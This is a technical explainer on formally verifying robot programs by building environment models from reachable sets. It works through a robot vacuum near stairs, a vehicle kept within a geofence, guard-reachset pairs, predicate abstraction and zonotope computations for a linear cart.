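# Building Verified Models of a Robot's Environment from Reachable Sets

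## Robot programs, their environments and reachable sets

Formal verification of robot software uses mathematical proof to show that a robot running a given program never enters a dangerous state, such as a collision or a fall. The proof covers every run of the robot, whereas a test covers only one. It requires descriptions of the program and its environment, which is everything the program interacts with but does not compute. The source code describes the program exactly. The environment has no such description, so engineers have to build an environment model that is simple enough to reason about but still allows everything the real environment can do. One way to build it is to compute reachable sets, which contain every state that a robot can get into within a limited time.

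Testing is the more common method, but in their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues judge that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots. One reason is that dangerous events are rare. Hsieh's doctoral dissertation, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (University of Illinois, 2023), cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to show that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

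### Why the robot's own motion belongs to the environment

A robot vacuum cleaner in a hallway that ends in a staircase might have a program that tells it to drive forward if the top step is at least 10 cm away and to stop otherwise. This rule does not guarantee that the vacuum stays upstairs, because "stop" is only a message to a motor controller, and what happens next depends on the vacuum's speed, its brakes and the floor. A proof about the program alone can establish which messages it sends, but a proof that the vacuum does not fall must also account for the motors and the floor.

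For this reason Hsieh counts both the road and the vehicle's dynamics, the laws by which it moves, as part of the environment. The environment is everything outside the program's own computation, so it includes the robot's body. It also includes a motor controller to which the program only sends targets, even though that controller is software too.

The vacuum has one variable of each kind that the boundary creates:

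- The percept d, which the program reads, is the distance to the top step in centimetres.
- The command u, which the program sends, is either "forward" or "stop".
- The hidden variable v, which the program cannot read, is the speed in centimetres per second. This vacuum has no speed sensor.

Hsieh calls commands "feedback" variables and hidden variables "latent" variables. A program may also keep its own variables, such as one that records which room it is cleaning.

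The program and the environment take turns in rounds. In each round, the program reads d and sets u, then the vacuum moves for half a second under that one command. The next round begins with a new reading. This assumes computation is instantaneous, a standard simplification when computing is much faster than physical movement.

Suppose the vacuum's top speed is 16 cm/s and it brakes at 64 cm/s² or harder. It then covers at most 8 cm in one round. After a "stop" at speed v, it slides at most v²/128 cm, which is at most v/8 for speeds up to 16 cm/s, and it comes to rest before the round ends.

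### Predicates, transition relations and reachable sets

A predicate is a condition on variables that is either true or false. It also stands for the set of states that satisfy it. The predicate d ≥ 0, "the vacuum has not passed the top step", stands for the set

{ (d, v) : d ≥ 0 }.

The logical "and" thus corresponds to the intersection of two sets, and "implies" to the inclusion of one set in another. A logical proof can therefore use a region computed by a geometric algorithm.

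A transition relation is the set of before-and-after pairs that a program or an environment allows in one step. As a predicate it uses primed variables for the values afterwards. For the vacuum's environment, one round looks like this:

- If u = forward, then d − 8 ≤ d′ ≤ d and 0 ≤ v′ ≤ 16.
- If u = stop, then d − v/8 ≤ d′ ≤ d and v′ = 0.

The relation allows many outcomes from one starting state without specifying which will occur. The range from d − 8 to d covers the effects of carpet, dust and a weak battery, so there is no need to model each one separately.

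The reachable set describes the motion itself. Write x for the whole physical state, here the pair (d, v), and ξ(x₀, u, t) for the state at time t of a robot that starts at x₀ under the constant command u. For a set X₀ of starting states, a set U₀ of commands and a time bound T, Hsieh defines

Reach(X₀, U₀, [0, T]) = { ξ(x₀, u, t) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U₀, 0 ≤ t ≤ T }.

If the vacuum starts 20 to 21 cm from the step, moves at up to 16 cm/s, and the command is "forward", it can be anywhere from 12 to 21 cm from the step during the next half second. The reachable set contains the positions the robot passes through as well as those where it ends up. Safety depends on both, because a drone can hit a wall in the middle of a round even if its planned final position is safe.

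An over-approximation is a set R that contains the true reachable set and may contain more. If Bad is the set of dangerous states, then

R ∩ Bad = ∅ implies Reach ∩ Bad = ∅,

because a set that misses Bad entirely cannot have a part that touches it. The reverse does not hold. When R overlaps Bad, the overlap may consist only of states that the robot never reaches.

A simplified model of the vacuum can raise a false alarm. An engineer might drop the speed v and write that after "stop" the vacuum slides up to 2 cm. This is true of every round, but the model allows a 2 cm slide in each "stop" round, so in the model a vacuum 9 cm from the step could creep over the edge in five rounds. The real vacuum slides once and stays put, so the alarm is false. Proving that the danger is real requires a real trajectory, such as a simulated or recorded run that ends on the stairs.

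### Why tools bound time and approximate

A robot under program control is a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with discrete switches. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard way to search such a system for unsafe states. The algorithm starts from the initial states, adds every state that the system can reach by letting time pass or by making a switch, and repeats until it finds no new states. It may never stop. For example, if the system contains an ever-growing counter, each repetition produces a new state.

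The safety question for hybrid systems is undecidable: no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Doyen and colleagues report that this holds even for stopwatch automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks that either run or stand still. Even when the question covers only a bounded period of time, it remains undecidable for systems in which each variable's rate of change may lie anywhere in a fixed interval, unless each variable either never rises or never falls.

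Reachability tools therefore compute an over-approximation of the reachable set for a bounded period, using shapes that a computer can store and combine. The computation required generally grows steeply with the number of continuous variables. The methods that scale best are less accurate, so in practice they produce looser sets and more false alarms.

### From one round to all rounds

Induction extends the proof beyond the half-second bound to the rest of the vacuum's working life. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. For the vacuum, the condition "there is always room to stop", meaning 0 ≤ v ≤ 16 and d ≥ v/8, is enough and can be proved in three lines.

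- Start: d = 100 and v = 0, so d ≥ v/8.
- Forward, which the program commands only if d ≥ 10: d′ ≥ 10 − 8 = 2 ≥ v′/8, because v′ ≤ 16.
- Stop: d′ ≥ d − v/8 ≥ 0 = v′/8.

The invariant implies d ≥ 0. Since the vacuum only rolls forwards, its closest approach in each round is at the end, so it never falls, however long it runs. Hsieh contrasts this guarantee with the model checker in DRONA, a framework for planning the motion of several robots. That model checker explores states only up to a chosen number of transitions.

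The safety condition d ≥ 0 would not have worked as the invariant. A vacuum 1 cm from the step at full speed satisfies it, but may be 1 cm over the edge after one "stop". That state never arises in practice, but d ≥ 0 alone does not rule it out. Hsieh's method for building environment models takes the invariant as given, so someone has to find the stronger condition, which here involves a variable that the program cannot read.

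### The two-step plan

Everything proved so far concerns a model. If somebody waxes the hallway and the braking drops to 40 cm/s², a vacuum at full speed slides 3.2 cm instead of 2 and can go down the stairs. The three lines remain valid mathematics about a different floor. A safety argument for the real robot therefore has two steps:

1. Prove the program safe against the environment model.
2. Show that the model allows everything the real environment does.

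The model's starting states must include the real ones, and T_real ⊆ T_model must hold over the variables in the model. Every run of the real robot is then also a run of the model, so if the model is safe, the real robot is too.

Widening the environment model makes it easier to cover real behaviour but harder to prove anything safe. A model that allows every real behaviour is an abstraction, and Hsieh calls it a safe abstraction if it also preserves the invariant. The main difficulty is comparing the model with reality. The comparison can be a proof if the real environment is a set of equations. For a machine, or a simulator whose equations nobody has written down, Hsieh samples its behaviour and estimates the probability of a mismatch. In that case, the overall guarantee combines proof with statistics and is no stronger than the statistical part.

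### Hand-written models and arbitrary percepts

An engineer wrote the vacuum's model above by hand, stating what the hardware does. This approach is old and still being developed. In *RoboWorld*, Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues offer a restricted form of English for writing such models, and software translates it into mathematics. They observe that roboticists usually have assumptions in mind about wind, room layout or the robot's weight but rarely record them precisely. They consider it infeasible to model any but the simplest environment completely, so they settle for assumptions that many environments could satisfy.

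Their running example is a firefighting drone. Its document describes an arena with a flat floor, one building, a home region and zero or more fires. The arena's width and depth are fixed, but its height has only a lower bound. The document also covers wind, rain and the drone's water tank, and a separate part links signals such as "fire detected" to these physical things.

Such a model is readable and can be as loose as its writer likes, but it covers only what the writer thought of. In RoboWorld, an environment has no wind unless a sentence mentions it, so a writer who forgets that sentence has assumed still air. The mathematics that follows is rigorous but does not test this assumption, and Baxter and colleagues leave it to stakeholders, such as the end users, to ensure that the requirements hold.

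In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) almost entirely avoid describing the physical world. They list the percepts a program could receive and let a model checker, which explores all possible executions, supply them in every combination. Their programs are "rational agents", which store information as explicit entries called beliefs. The researchers prove properties of these beliefs, such as that the agent never believes that something bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens.

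In one case from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a buried person. Each time it looks, the model checker tries both "sees a human" and "sees no human". Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. To prove that it actually finds the person, they had to add by hand the assumptions that the sensors and motors work correctly and that the person does not move. These assumptions about the physical world become explicit conditions on the theorem, as they intended.

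If the vacuum's model allowed arbitrary percepts, d could jump from 100 to 3 and back to 50 between rounds. We could still prove that the program never commands "forward" on a reading below 10, whatever the floor is made of. But the vacuum's next position could be anywhere, including on the stairs, so we could not prove that it stays upstairs. Allowing any percept lets the model cover reality with almost no effort, but makes it useless for claims about where the robot goes. Dennis and colleagues accept this, and say that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects".

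The method can also take a lot of computing time. In their study of satellite control, checking a satellite whose thrusters could not fail took 10 seconds and 33 states. Checking a property with possible failures in all three thrusters took nearly 1 hour 19 minutes and 16,609 states. For a stronger property, they had to limit the failures to one thruster because the full version was too large to construct in reasonable time. Some of the combinations the model checker explores also make little physical sense. In a cruise-control example, it explored a case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, although they point out that a faulty sensor might report this. But in the satellite program, the checks exposed rapid sequences of events that earlier simulation and testing had missed, such as a thruster that breaks again after a repair.

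A model built from reachable sets is tighter than one that allows arbitrary percepts, and it depends less on an engineer's memory than a hand-written model does. The dynamics determine which next states are possible, and the computation includes them all. Hsieh writes each computed set into the model as a guard-reachset pair, which consists of two predicates. If the guard holds before a round, the state satisfies the reachset predicate throughout that round. However, somebody has to supply the dynamics, as equations or as a simulator, and an error in them carries over into the model.

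## A vehicle driving between two points, from reachable set to safety proof

The running example in Hsieh's dissertation is a vehicle that drives back and forth along a straight line between a home base at 0 metres and a workplace at 100 metres. It may overshoot its target by up to 5% of the trip's distance, so a trip from home to work can take it as far as 105 metres. The safety requirement is that the vehicle never leaves a region called a geofence. The example is small enough to check by hand, and it shows how a computed reachable set is used in a safety proof.

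### The program and the environment model

The percept is pos, the vehicle's position. The command is tgt, the target position that a low-level controller drives towards. The program also has an internal variable, the mode, which is either "go to work" or "go home". In "go to work" mode, it sends the target 100 every round until it reads pos as exactly 100. It then switches to "go home" and sends 0 every round until it reads exactly 0. The vehicle starts at home in "go home" mode, so the program's first step is to switch modes and send it to work.

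The environment model has one hidden variable, a clock clk. It allows any round that satisfies these conditions:

- clk′ > clk.
- If tgt = pos, then pos′ = pos.
- If tgt ≠ pos, then 0 ≤ (pos′ − pos)/(tgt − pos) ≤ 1.05.

The fraction measures how much of the distance to the target the vehicle has covered. It is 0 if the vehicle has not moved, 1 if it is at the target, and 1.05 if it has overshot by the full 5%. The new position therefore lies between pos and 1.05·tgt − 0.05·pos.

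The model puts no limit on speed. In one of Hsieh's sample runs, the vehicle covers 105 metres in a tenth of a second. That speed is absurd, but the model is still valid because it only has to include what the real vehicle does.

### Four proof obligations

Hsieh divides the safety proof into four proof obligations, separate statements that must all hold. Safe stands for the safety requirement, Inv for the proposed invariant, and Aux for an auxiliary predicate that describes what the program has just guaranteed.

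- **Initial states:** every initial state satisfies Inv.
- **Safety:** Inv implies Safe.
- **Program step:** if Inv holds before the program's step, then Inv and Aux both hold after it.
- **Environment step:** if Inv and Aux both hold before the environment's step, then Inv holds after it.

Since the program and the environment take turns, Inv holds at the start and after every step, and Safe holds with it.

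For the vehicle, Aux is "tgt = 0 or tgt = 100". Inv restricts only the position, so without Aux the proof would have to show that the environment step keeps the vehicle inside the geofence even with a target of 1,000, which no vehicle could do. The program never sends such a target, and Aux lets the environment's half of the proof assume this.

The program changes only its own variables and the command, while the environment changes only the percepts and hidden variables, so we can check the two steps separately. If an engineer fits different motors, we don't have to prove the program step again as long as Inv and Aux stay the same.

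An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data can be satisfied, can do the checking. For the environment step it looks for values that satisfy

Inv ∧ Aux ∧ T_model ∧ ¬Inv′,

where T_model is the model's transition relation and Inv′ is the invariant applied to the values after the step. If no such values exist, the obligation holds. If the solver finds some, they form a counterexample.

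### A geofence that fails and one that holds

The obvious geofence is [−5, 105], because a trip between home and work overshoots by at most 5 metres. Inv and Safe are both the condition −5 ≤ pos ≤ 105, so Inv implies Safe. The starting position 0 satisfies Inv. The program step does not move the vehicle and always sends 0 or 100, so it preserves Inv and establishes Aux.

The environment step fails. A vehicle at −5 with target 100 has 105 metres to cover rather than 100, so it can overshoot by 5.25 metres:

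−5 + 1.05 × 105 = 105.25.

Moving each end of the geofence out by a metre repairs the proof. From −6, the vehicle can reach −6 + 1.05 × 106 = 105.3, which is inside the new limit of 106. When it heads home from 106, it can reach 106 − 1.05 × 106 = −5.3, which is inside the new limit of −6. These are the worst cases because the overshoot is largest when the vehicle starts as far as possible from its target.

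For a margin of m metres beyond home and work, the furthest point is 105 + 0.05m. The proof needs

105 + 0.05m ≤ 100 + m, so m ≥ 5/0.95 ≈ 5.26.

Hsieh's general condition is that home and work must both lie between (a + ρb)/(1 + ρ) and (ρa + b)/(1 + ρ), where [a, b] is the geofence and ρ is the overshoot fraction. For [−5, 105], this range runs from about 0.24 to 99.76, which narrowly excludes both.

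However, the counterexample at −5 is a false alarm. The program changes the target only when it reads exactly 0 or 100, so every trip to work begins at 0. The vehicle can be at −5 only while heading home, and it must return to 0 before the program sends it to work again. The geofence [−5, 105] is therefore safe, but it is not an inductive invariant.

A stronger invariant that includes the mode proves the tighter geofence:

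- In "go to work" mode, 0 ≤ pos ≤ 105.
- In "go home" mode, −5 ≤ pos ≤ 100.

Aux must now link the target to the mode, with 100 for "go to work" and 0 for "go home". A vehicle heading for work from a position between 0 and 100 does not move backwards and gets no further than 105 − 0.05·pos, which is at most 105. If it starts between 100 and 105, it moves back no further than 99.75. The trip home is symmetric. The program switches modes only at 0 and 100, and both positions lie in both ranges, so the program step also preserves the invariant.

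An engineer can choose between a simple invariant that needs a margin of 5.26 metres and a more detailed one that needs only 5 metres.

### Carrying the proof over to a more realistic vehicle

Hsieh next considers a more realistic environment, in which the vehicle's velocity is an extra hidden variable. A round lasts at most T seconds. The velocity is κ·(tgt − pos), where κ is a constant of the low-level controller. After t seconds, the vehicle has moved by velocity × t. Hsieh requires κ ≤ 1.05/T. For example, if T is 5 seconds, κ can be at most 0.21, and a vehicle leaving home for work travels at up to 21 metres per second.

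To show that the safety proof also applies to this vehicle, we need a simulation relation. It relates states of the real environment to states of the model so that three conditions hold:

- **Equal percepts:** in any two related states, the program reads the same values.
- **Matching starts:** every initial state of the real environment is related to some initial state of the model.
- **Matching moves:** if a real state and a model state are related, and the real environment can move to a new state under some command, then the model can move under the same command to a state related to that new state.

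Hsieh's formula for the condition on percepts is printed backwards, so it makes any two states with equal percepts related. His explanation of the formula gives the condition above, which is the one the proof requires.

If the model is safe, then so is the real vehicle, by induction on the number of steps. Suppose that so far the program's variables, the percepts and the command are the same in both systems, and the environment states are related. When the program moves, it reads the same values in both systems, so the model allows the same move. When the real environment moves, the condition on moves guarantees a matching move in the model. So every combination of percepts and program variables that occurs in the real system also occurs in the model. Safe depends only on those variables, so if it always holds in the model, it always holds for the real vehicle.

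This would not work for a speed limit. The simple model has no velocity, so a proof about the model cannot establish anything about velocity.

In practice, a simple relation is enough. If the real environment has all the model's variables and perhaps some more, we can relate each real state to the model state we get by dropping the extra variables. We then only need to check the two inclusions from the two-step plan, one for the initial states and one for the transition relations.

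For the vehicle, dropping the velocity leaves

(pos′ − pos)/(tgt − pos) = κt,

which lies between 0 and κT, and κT is at most 1.05. If the vehicle is already at its target, its velocity is zero and it stays there. The clock always moves forward. The simple model therefore allows every move of the more realistic vehicle, and the geofence proof covers both. If κ were 0.25 instead of 0.21, the vehicle could travel from 0 to 125 in one round. The model does not allow this move, so the proof would not apply.

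### Guard-reachset pairs

The comparison was easy because the more realistic vehicle has a formula for its next position. Most robots have only a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the physical state and u is the command. Such equations generally have no closed-form solution, so an engineer cannot write T_real as a predicate for a solver, but can compute a reachable set and write that as a predicate instead.

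Let X₀ be a set of starting states and U₀ a set of commands. The program reads z = h(x), where the output function h describes the sensors. In a guard-reachset pair, the guard G concerns the values before a round and the reachset predicate RS those afterwards. They must satisfy two containments:

- If G holds, then x ∈ X₀, z = h(x) and u ∈ U₀.
- If x′ ∈ Reach(X₀, U₀, [0, T]) and z′ = h(x′), then RS holds.

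The guard must admit only starts covered by the computation, but it need not admit all of them. Suppose a tool computes that a vehicle starting between 0 and 10 with target 0 stays between −0.5 and 10. If the guard admitted starts up to 20, the model would place a vehicle that is at 20 between −0.5 and 10. The reachset predicate must contain the whole computed set and may be larger.

The environment model is the transition relation "G implies RS". To prove that it is an abstraction, we take any real move from x to x′ under a command u, lasting a time t between 0 and T.

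- If G holds before the move, then x ∈ X₀ and u ∈ U₀. The new state x′ is therefore in Reach(X₀, U₀, [0, T]), so RS holds and the model allows the move.
- If G does not hold before the move, then "G implies RS" is true whatever x′ is, so the model allows the move.

The model thus allows every real move. Because f does not depend on the time of day, a set computed for a round that starts at time zero is also valid for every later round.

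#### Why the pair covers every moment of the round

Suppose the vehicle leaves home, passes through 105 after three seconds, and is back at 100 when the round ends after five. A relation that described only the ends of rounds would list 100 as the next position. We could then "prove" that the vehicle stays within a geofence of [−1, 101], although it was outside it at 105.

Hsieh's real transition relation therefore includes every time from 0 to T. The position 105 is a possible next state, so the environment-step obligation correctly fails for [−1, 101]. Since t = 0 is included, the reachable set always contains the starting states.

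#### Why the guards must cover the invariant

A pair restricts the next state only when its guard is true. For example, a pair might have the guard "0 ≤ pos ≤ 10 and tgt = 100" and the reachset predicate "0 ≤ pos′ ≤ 105". If the vehicle is at 50, the guard is false, so the model allows it to be at 10,000 next. This makes the model sound even if nobody has computed anything about the vehicle, but a single such state is enough to make the environment step fail.

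The guards must therefore cover every state that satisfies both Inv and Aux:

Inv ∧ Aux implies G₁ ∨ G₂ ∨ … ∨ Gₙ.

For the geofence [−6, 106], two pairs are enough. One has the guard "−6 ≤ pos ≤ 106 and tgt = 100", and the other has the same guard but with tgt = 0. In both, the vehicle can reach only positions between −6 and 106. Each reachset predicate is then the same as Inv, so the environment step follows immediately.

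Aux also reduces the work here, because it limits the computation to two targets. A robot that moves in two or three dimensions may need many starts and targets, but an engineer can often use symmetry in its motion to cover many of them by shifting or rotating one computed set.

Hsieh's procedure generates pairs and then verifies them. A reachability tool such as DryVR, which works from simulations, produces the sets. The engineer then checks whether the resulting model preserves Inv. If it does, the model is a safe abstraction, but a failed check may indicate either a real problem or a false alarm.

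### What a pair loses, and how several pairs recover it

A guard-reachset pair does not record which start leads to which end. For example, when the guard is "−6 ≤ pos ≤ 106 and tgt = 100", a real vehicle at 95 can only be between 95 and 100.25 during the next round, but the model allows any position between −6 and 106, because some other start in the guard could lead there. This is precise enough to show that the vehicle stays within the geofence, but not that it approaches its workplace.

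Smaller guards give tighter results. For a target of 100, the overshoot rule gives the following ranges:

| Start allowed by the guard | Positions during the round |
|---|---|
| −6 to 106 | −6 to 106 |
| 90 to 100 | 90 to 100.5 |
| 94 to 96 | 94 to 100.3 |
| exactly 95 | 95 to 100.25 |

An engineer can combine pairs by joining them with "and":

(G₁ implies RS₁) ∧ (G₂ implies RS₂) ∧ … ∧ (Gₙ implies RSₙ).

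If a state satisfies several guards, the next state must satisfy all the corresponding reachset predicates. At 95, the first three pairs in the table all apply, and the tightest one limits the next position to between 94 and 100.3. Adding a pair never excludes a real move, because each pair's transition relation allows every real move and so their intersection does too. The engineer can therefore start with a few coarse pairs and add finer ones where the proof needs them.

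For example, two pairs show that a vehicle between 90 and 105 stays in that range while its target is 100, which the single coarse pair could not show. Starting positions from 90 to 100 lead to positions from 90 to 100.5, and starting positions from 100 to 105 lead to positions from 99.75 to 105.

Splitting by command also helps. If one pair covers all starts in [−5, 105] and both targets, its reachset predicate is [−5.25, 105.25], and the tight geofence fails. With one pair for each target, the engineer can use the ranges from the stronger invariant, which are starts in [0, 105] for target 100 and [−5, 100] for target 0. Each range leads back into itself, so the tight geofence holds.

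Another approach keeps the link between start and end by describing both in one formula. *Relational Abstractions for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari, 2011) replaces the continuous motion with a relation between each state and every state reachable from it at any later time. The user chooses the form of the relation, such as linear inequalities, and the method works out the specific relation for linear or nonlinear dynamics. The vehicle's hand-written overshoot rule is a relation of this kind, since it compares pos′ with pos. The rule gives the exact range for every start, whereas pairs would need a separate guard for each start.

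These relations have no time bound. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari developed a timed version for controllers that read their sensors and issue commands periodically. This version is closer to Hsieh's rounds. Pairs are less precise than either kind of relation, but any reachability tool that returns a set can produce them.

### Adding a known sensor error

So far the program has read the true position. Suppose instead that the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, so a vehicle at x may produce any reading from x − 0.2 to x + 0.2. The output function h then gives a range of readings instead of one, but the proof that a pair is an abstraction stays the same.

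The safest approach is to keep the true position x in the model as a hidden variable. If the low-level controller still moves the vehicle as before, the reachable positions do not change. The reachset predicate only has to allow for the readings:

−6 ≤ x′ ≤ 106 and |pos′ − x′| ≤ 0.2.

The readings can now range from −6.2 to 106.2, although the vehicle itself stays between −6 and 106. The proof for that geofence still works because it doesn't depend on where the program changes the target. The proof for the tight geofence does depend on this. If the program reads 0 when the vehicle is at −0.2 and sends it to work from there, the vehicle can reach 105.01.

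Leaving out x and describing only the readings would simplify the model, but the sensor error would then count twice. If the guard admits readings from 0 to 10 with target 100, the vehicle may actually start anywhere from −0.2 to 10.2. It can reach positions from −0.2 to 105.01, so the next reading can be anything from −0.4 to 105.21.

This model also isn't enough to prove that the vehicle stays within any bounded geofence. If the reading is 106, the true position could be 106.2, and the next reading could be 106.4 even if the vehicle has not moved. In the model, this can repeat from 106.4, so the reading can increase without limit. As with the vacuum's false alarm, this happens because the model lacks a hidden variable that would stop small movements from adding up.

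### Predicate abstraction

All of this takes Inv as given, but predicate abstraction can find an invariant by searching. *Predicate Abstraction for Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, Dang and Ivančić) applies it to systems that switch between several modes, each with linear dynamics and possibly a bounded disturbance. The user supplies a list of predicates that divide the continuous states into cells. All states in a cell satisfy the same predicates. With k predicates, each mode can have up to 2ᵏ cells.

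The algorithm treats each combination of a mode and a cell as one abstract state. It adds a transition from one abstract state to another if a point in the first can move to a point in the second, either by continuous motion or by a switch of mode. For continuous motion, it over-approximates the reachable set from the first cell and checks which other cells that set touches. It then searches this graph for an unsafe state. Every state the real system can reach lies in a cell that the search reaches, so if the search finds nothing unsafe, the system is safe.

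The running example of Alur and colleagues is a thermostat with three modes (heating, cooling and self-check). The temperature must stay above 4.5 during a self-check. The thermostat enters the self-check only after at least two time units of heating, when the temperature is at least 9, and stays there for at most one time unit. During the check, the temperature drops at a rate of half its current value, so it never falls below 9e^(−1/2) ≈ 5.46. The tool confirms that the thermostat is safe using ten predicates. These allow 3,072 combinations of mode and truth values, but only 108 contain any states. The search reaches 35 of those 108, and all 35 are safe.

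The same idea can be applied to the vehicle by hand. The six predicates pos ≥ −5, pos ≥ 0, pos ≤ 0, pos ≥ 100, pos ≤ 100 and pos ≤ 105 divide the line into seven cells, which makes 14 abstract states with the two modes. Starting from home, the search reaches eight of them, which cover 0 to 105 in "go to work" mode and −5 to 100 in "go home" mode. These ranges are the stronger invariant that proved the tight geofence.

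The result depends on the choice of predicates. Without the two that single out 0, the vehicle is in a cell that runs from −5 to just below 100 when it leaves home. The search considers every point in that cell, including −5, so it raises the same false alarm of 105.25. Alur and colleagues suggest starting with the conditions already in the system's description, such as those for switching modes, but their algorithm leaves the choice to the user.

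Cells, like guard-reachset pairs, don't record which start state leads to which end state. One trajectory may lead from cell A to cell B and another from B to C, even though no single trajectory leads from A through B to C. The search would then report C as reachable. To avoid some of these false alarms, Alur and colleagues ignore paths with two continuous movements in a row. This is sound because two real consecutive movements in the same mode form one longer movement, which the search already considers from A.

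The number of cells is usually far below the theoretical maximum. In a cruise-control example with five continuous variables, 17 predicates could produce 131,072 cells, but only 785 were non-empty, and the search reached 55 abstract states. A harder example, in which a robot had to avoid part of a grid, needed 55 predicates. The search took about 30 minutes and reached nearly 1,700 abstract states. On this example, a tool that computed reachable sets without predicates could not prove safety with large time steps and otherwise ran out of memory.

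Hsieh's method doesn't need such a search when the invariant is given, because each proof obligation concerns a single step. It also works for any dynamics whose reachable sets some tool can compute. Tiwari's *Abstractions for Hybrid Systems* also builds finite abstractions, but uses qualitative reasoning for the continuous motion.

Alur and colleagues also prove that if a system stays more than a distance δ from every unsafe state for up to n mode switches and a total time τ, some finite list of predicates is enough for their algorithm to prove it safe within those limits. They prove this by computing over-approximations of the reachable sets, with time steps small enough to keep the error below δ, and using the faces of the resulting shapes as predicates. A user who followed the proof to find the predicates would therefore have to compute the reachable sets first.

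## A cart with a linear controller, and how sets are computed for linear dynamics

The vehicle that drives between home and work obeys a simple overshoot rule, so its reachable sets can be computed with one line of arithmetic. When a differential equation describes a robot's motion, a tool has to compute them. Linear equations, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables, are the easiest.

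Consider a cart on a straight track with a low-level controller that drives it towards a target. Let e be the cart's position minus its target, in metres, and v its velocity in metres per second. The cart obeys

de/dt = v and dv/dt = −2e − 3v.

The term −2e pulls the cart towards the target, and −3v slows it. Each round lasts one second, and the target stays fixed during the round. With x = (e, v), the two equations become dx/dt = Ax, where A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−2, −3).

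### The state at the end of a round

A linear equation has an exact solution, x(t) = exp(At)·x(0). The matrix exponential exp(At) is the sum of the series I + At + (At)²/2! + (At)³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix. For the cart, writing s for exp(−t), it has the rows

(2s − s², s − s²) and (−2s + 2s², −s + 2s²).

After one second, the rows of the state-transition matrix are about (0.600, 0.233) and (−0.465, −0.097). A cart that starts at rest 10 metres short of its target is then 6.00 metres short and moving at 4.65 m/s.

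The same matrix moves a whole set of starting states at once. Suppose e lies between −10.5 and −9.5 and v between −0.2 and 0.2. A tool can store this rectangle as a zonotope, a shape that consists of a centre c and some vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 }.

The rectangle has centre (−10, 0) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2). To find the set after one second, the tool multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. The new centre is (−6.004, 4.651), and the new generators are (0.300, −0.233) and (0.047, −0.019). Adding up the absolute values of the generators shows how far each variable can stray from the centre, which gives about

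−6.35 ≤ e ≤ −5.66 and 4.40 ≤ v ≤ 4.90.

The zonotope is a thin parallelogram because the carts that started furthest from the target are also the fastest. The box has more than 17 times the zonotope's area because it also contains combinations that never occur, such as the nearest position with the highest speed.

### The states during the round

A guard-reachset pair has to cover every moment of the round. The convex hull of the starting set and the final set is too small to do this. It contains every straight line between a point of one set and a point of the other, but real trajectories are curved and can leave the hull. For example, a cart that starts 10.5 metres short reaches 5.25 m/s after 0.69 seconds and then slows down, but no point in the hull has a velocity above 4.90 m/s.

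Tools therefore divide the round into short steps of length δ, over which the curve is almost straight, and widen the hull for the first step by an error margin. Doyen and colleagues give a formula for a margin that is always large enough:

μ·(exp(‖A‖δ) − 1 − ‖A‖δ).

Here μ is the largest absolute value of any variable in the starting set, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of A. For the cart, μ is 10.5 and ‖A‖ is 5. The formula bounds everything in the exponential series after the first two terms, which describe motion in a straight line. The margin shrinks quickly with the step:

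| Step | Margin on e (m) and v (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 1,495 |
| 0.1 s | 1.56 |
| 0.01 s | 0.013 |

With a step of 0.01 seconds, the first set Ω₀ is the hull of the starting set and its image after 0.01 seconds, widened by 0.013 in both variables. The other sets follow by repeated multiplication:

Ωₖ₊₁ = exp(Aδ)·Ωₖ.

Ω₀ contains every state between 0 and 0.01 seconds, so Ω₁ contains every state between 0.01 and 0.02 seconds, and so on. A hundred sets cover the round. Their combined range is

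−10.52 ≤ e ≤ −5.64 and −0.22 ≤ v ≤ 5.26.

Each of these four limits is within 0.02 of the exact one. For a target at 100 metres, the resulting pair has the guard "tgt = 100, 89.5 ≤ pos ≤ 90.5 and −0.2 ≤ v ≤ 0.2" and the reachset predicate "89.48 ≤ pos′ ≤ 94.36 and −0.22 ≤ v′ ≤ 5.26".

*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer formula that bounds the error in each variable separately and widens only the far end of the hull. For the cart's first step, the margin is only 0.0011 for e and 0.0033 for v. With a one-second step, the margins would still be too large to be useful, at about 46 metres for e and 159 m/s for v.

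### Adding disturbances

Suppose bumps and slight slopes change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s². The equation becomes dx/dt = Ax + w, where w can be any value in a set W and can change at any moment. Because the equation is linear, the disturbed state is the undisturbed state plus the state that the disturbance alone would produce in a cart starting at rest on its target.

A tool therefore computes a set V that contains everything the disturbance alone can do in one step, and adds it each time:

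Ωₖ₊₁ = exp(Aδ)·Ωₖ ⊕ V.

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. The first set Ω₀ also has to allow for V. The resulting sets contain the cart's path whatever the sequence of bumps.

Doyen and colleagues' formula makes V a square that extends (0.1/5)·(exp(5δ) − 1) in each direction, or about 0.001 for a step of 0.01 seconds. By the end of the round, these squares have added 0.106 metres to each end of the range of e, while the real disturbance can add only 0.020 metres. The estimate is too high because the square lets a bump move the cart's position directly, but a real bump changes the velocity first. Bjørn and colleagues use a set that is almost flat in the direction of e and adds only 0.021 metres.

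### The wrapping effect

Each Minkowski sum makes the set more complicated. A zonotope gains the generators of V at every step, and a polytope stored by its corners can gain corners much faster. A tool can replace the set with a simpler one that contains it, such as a box, but doing this at every step can compound the error until the set is too large to be useful.

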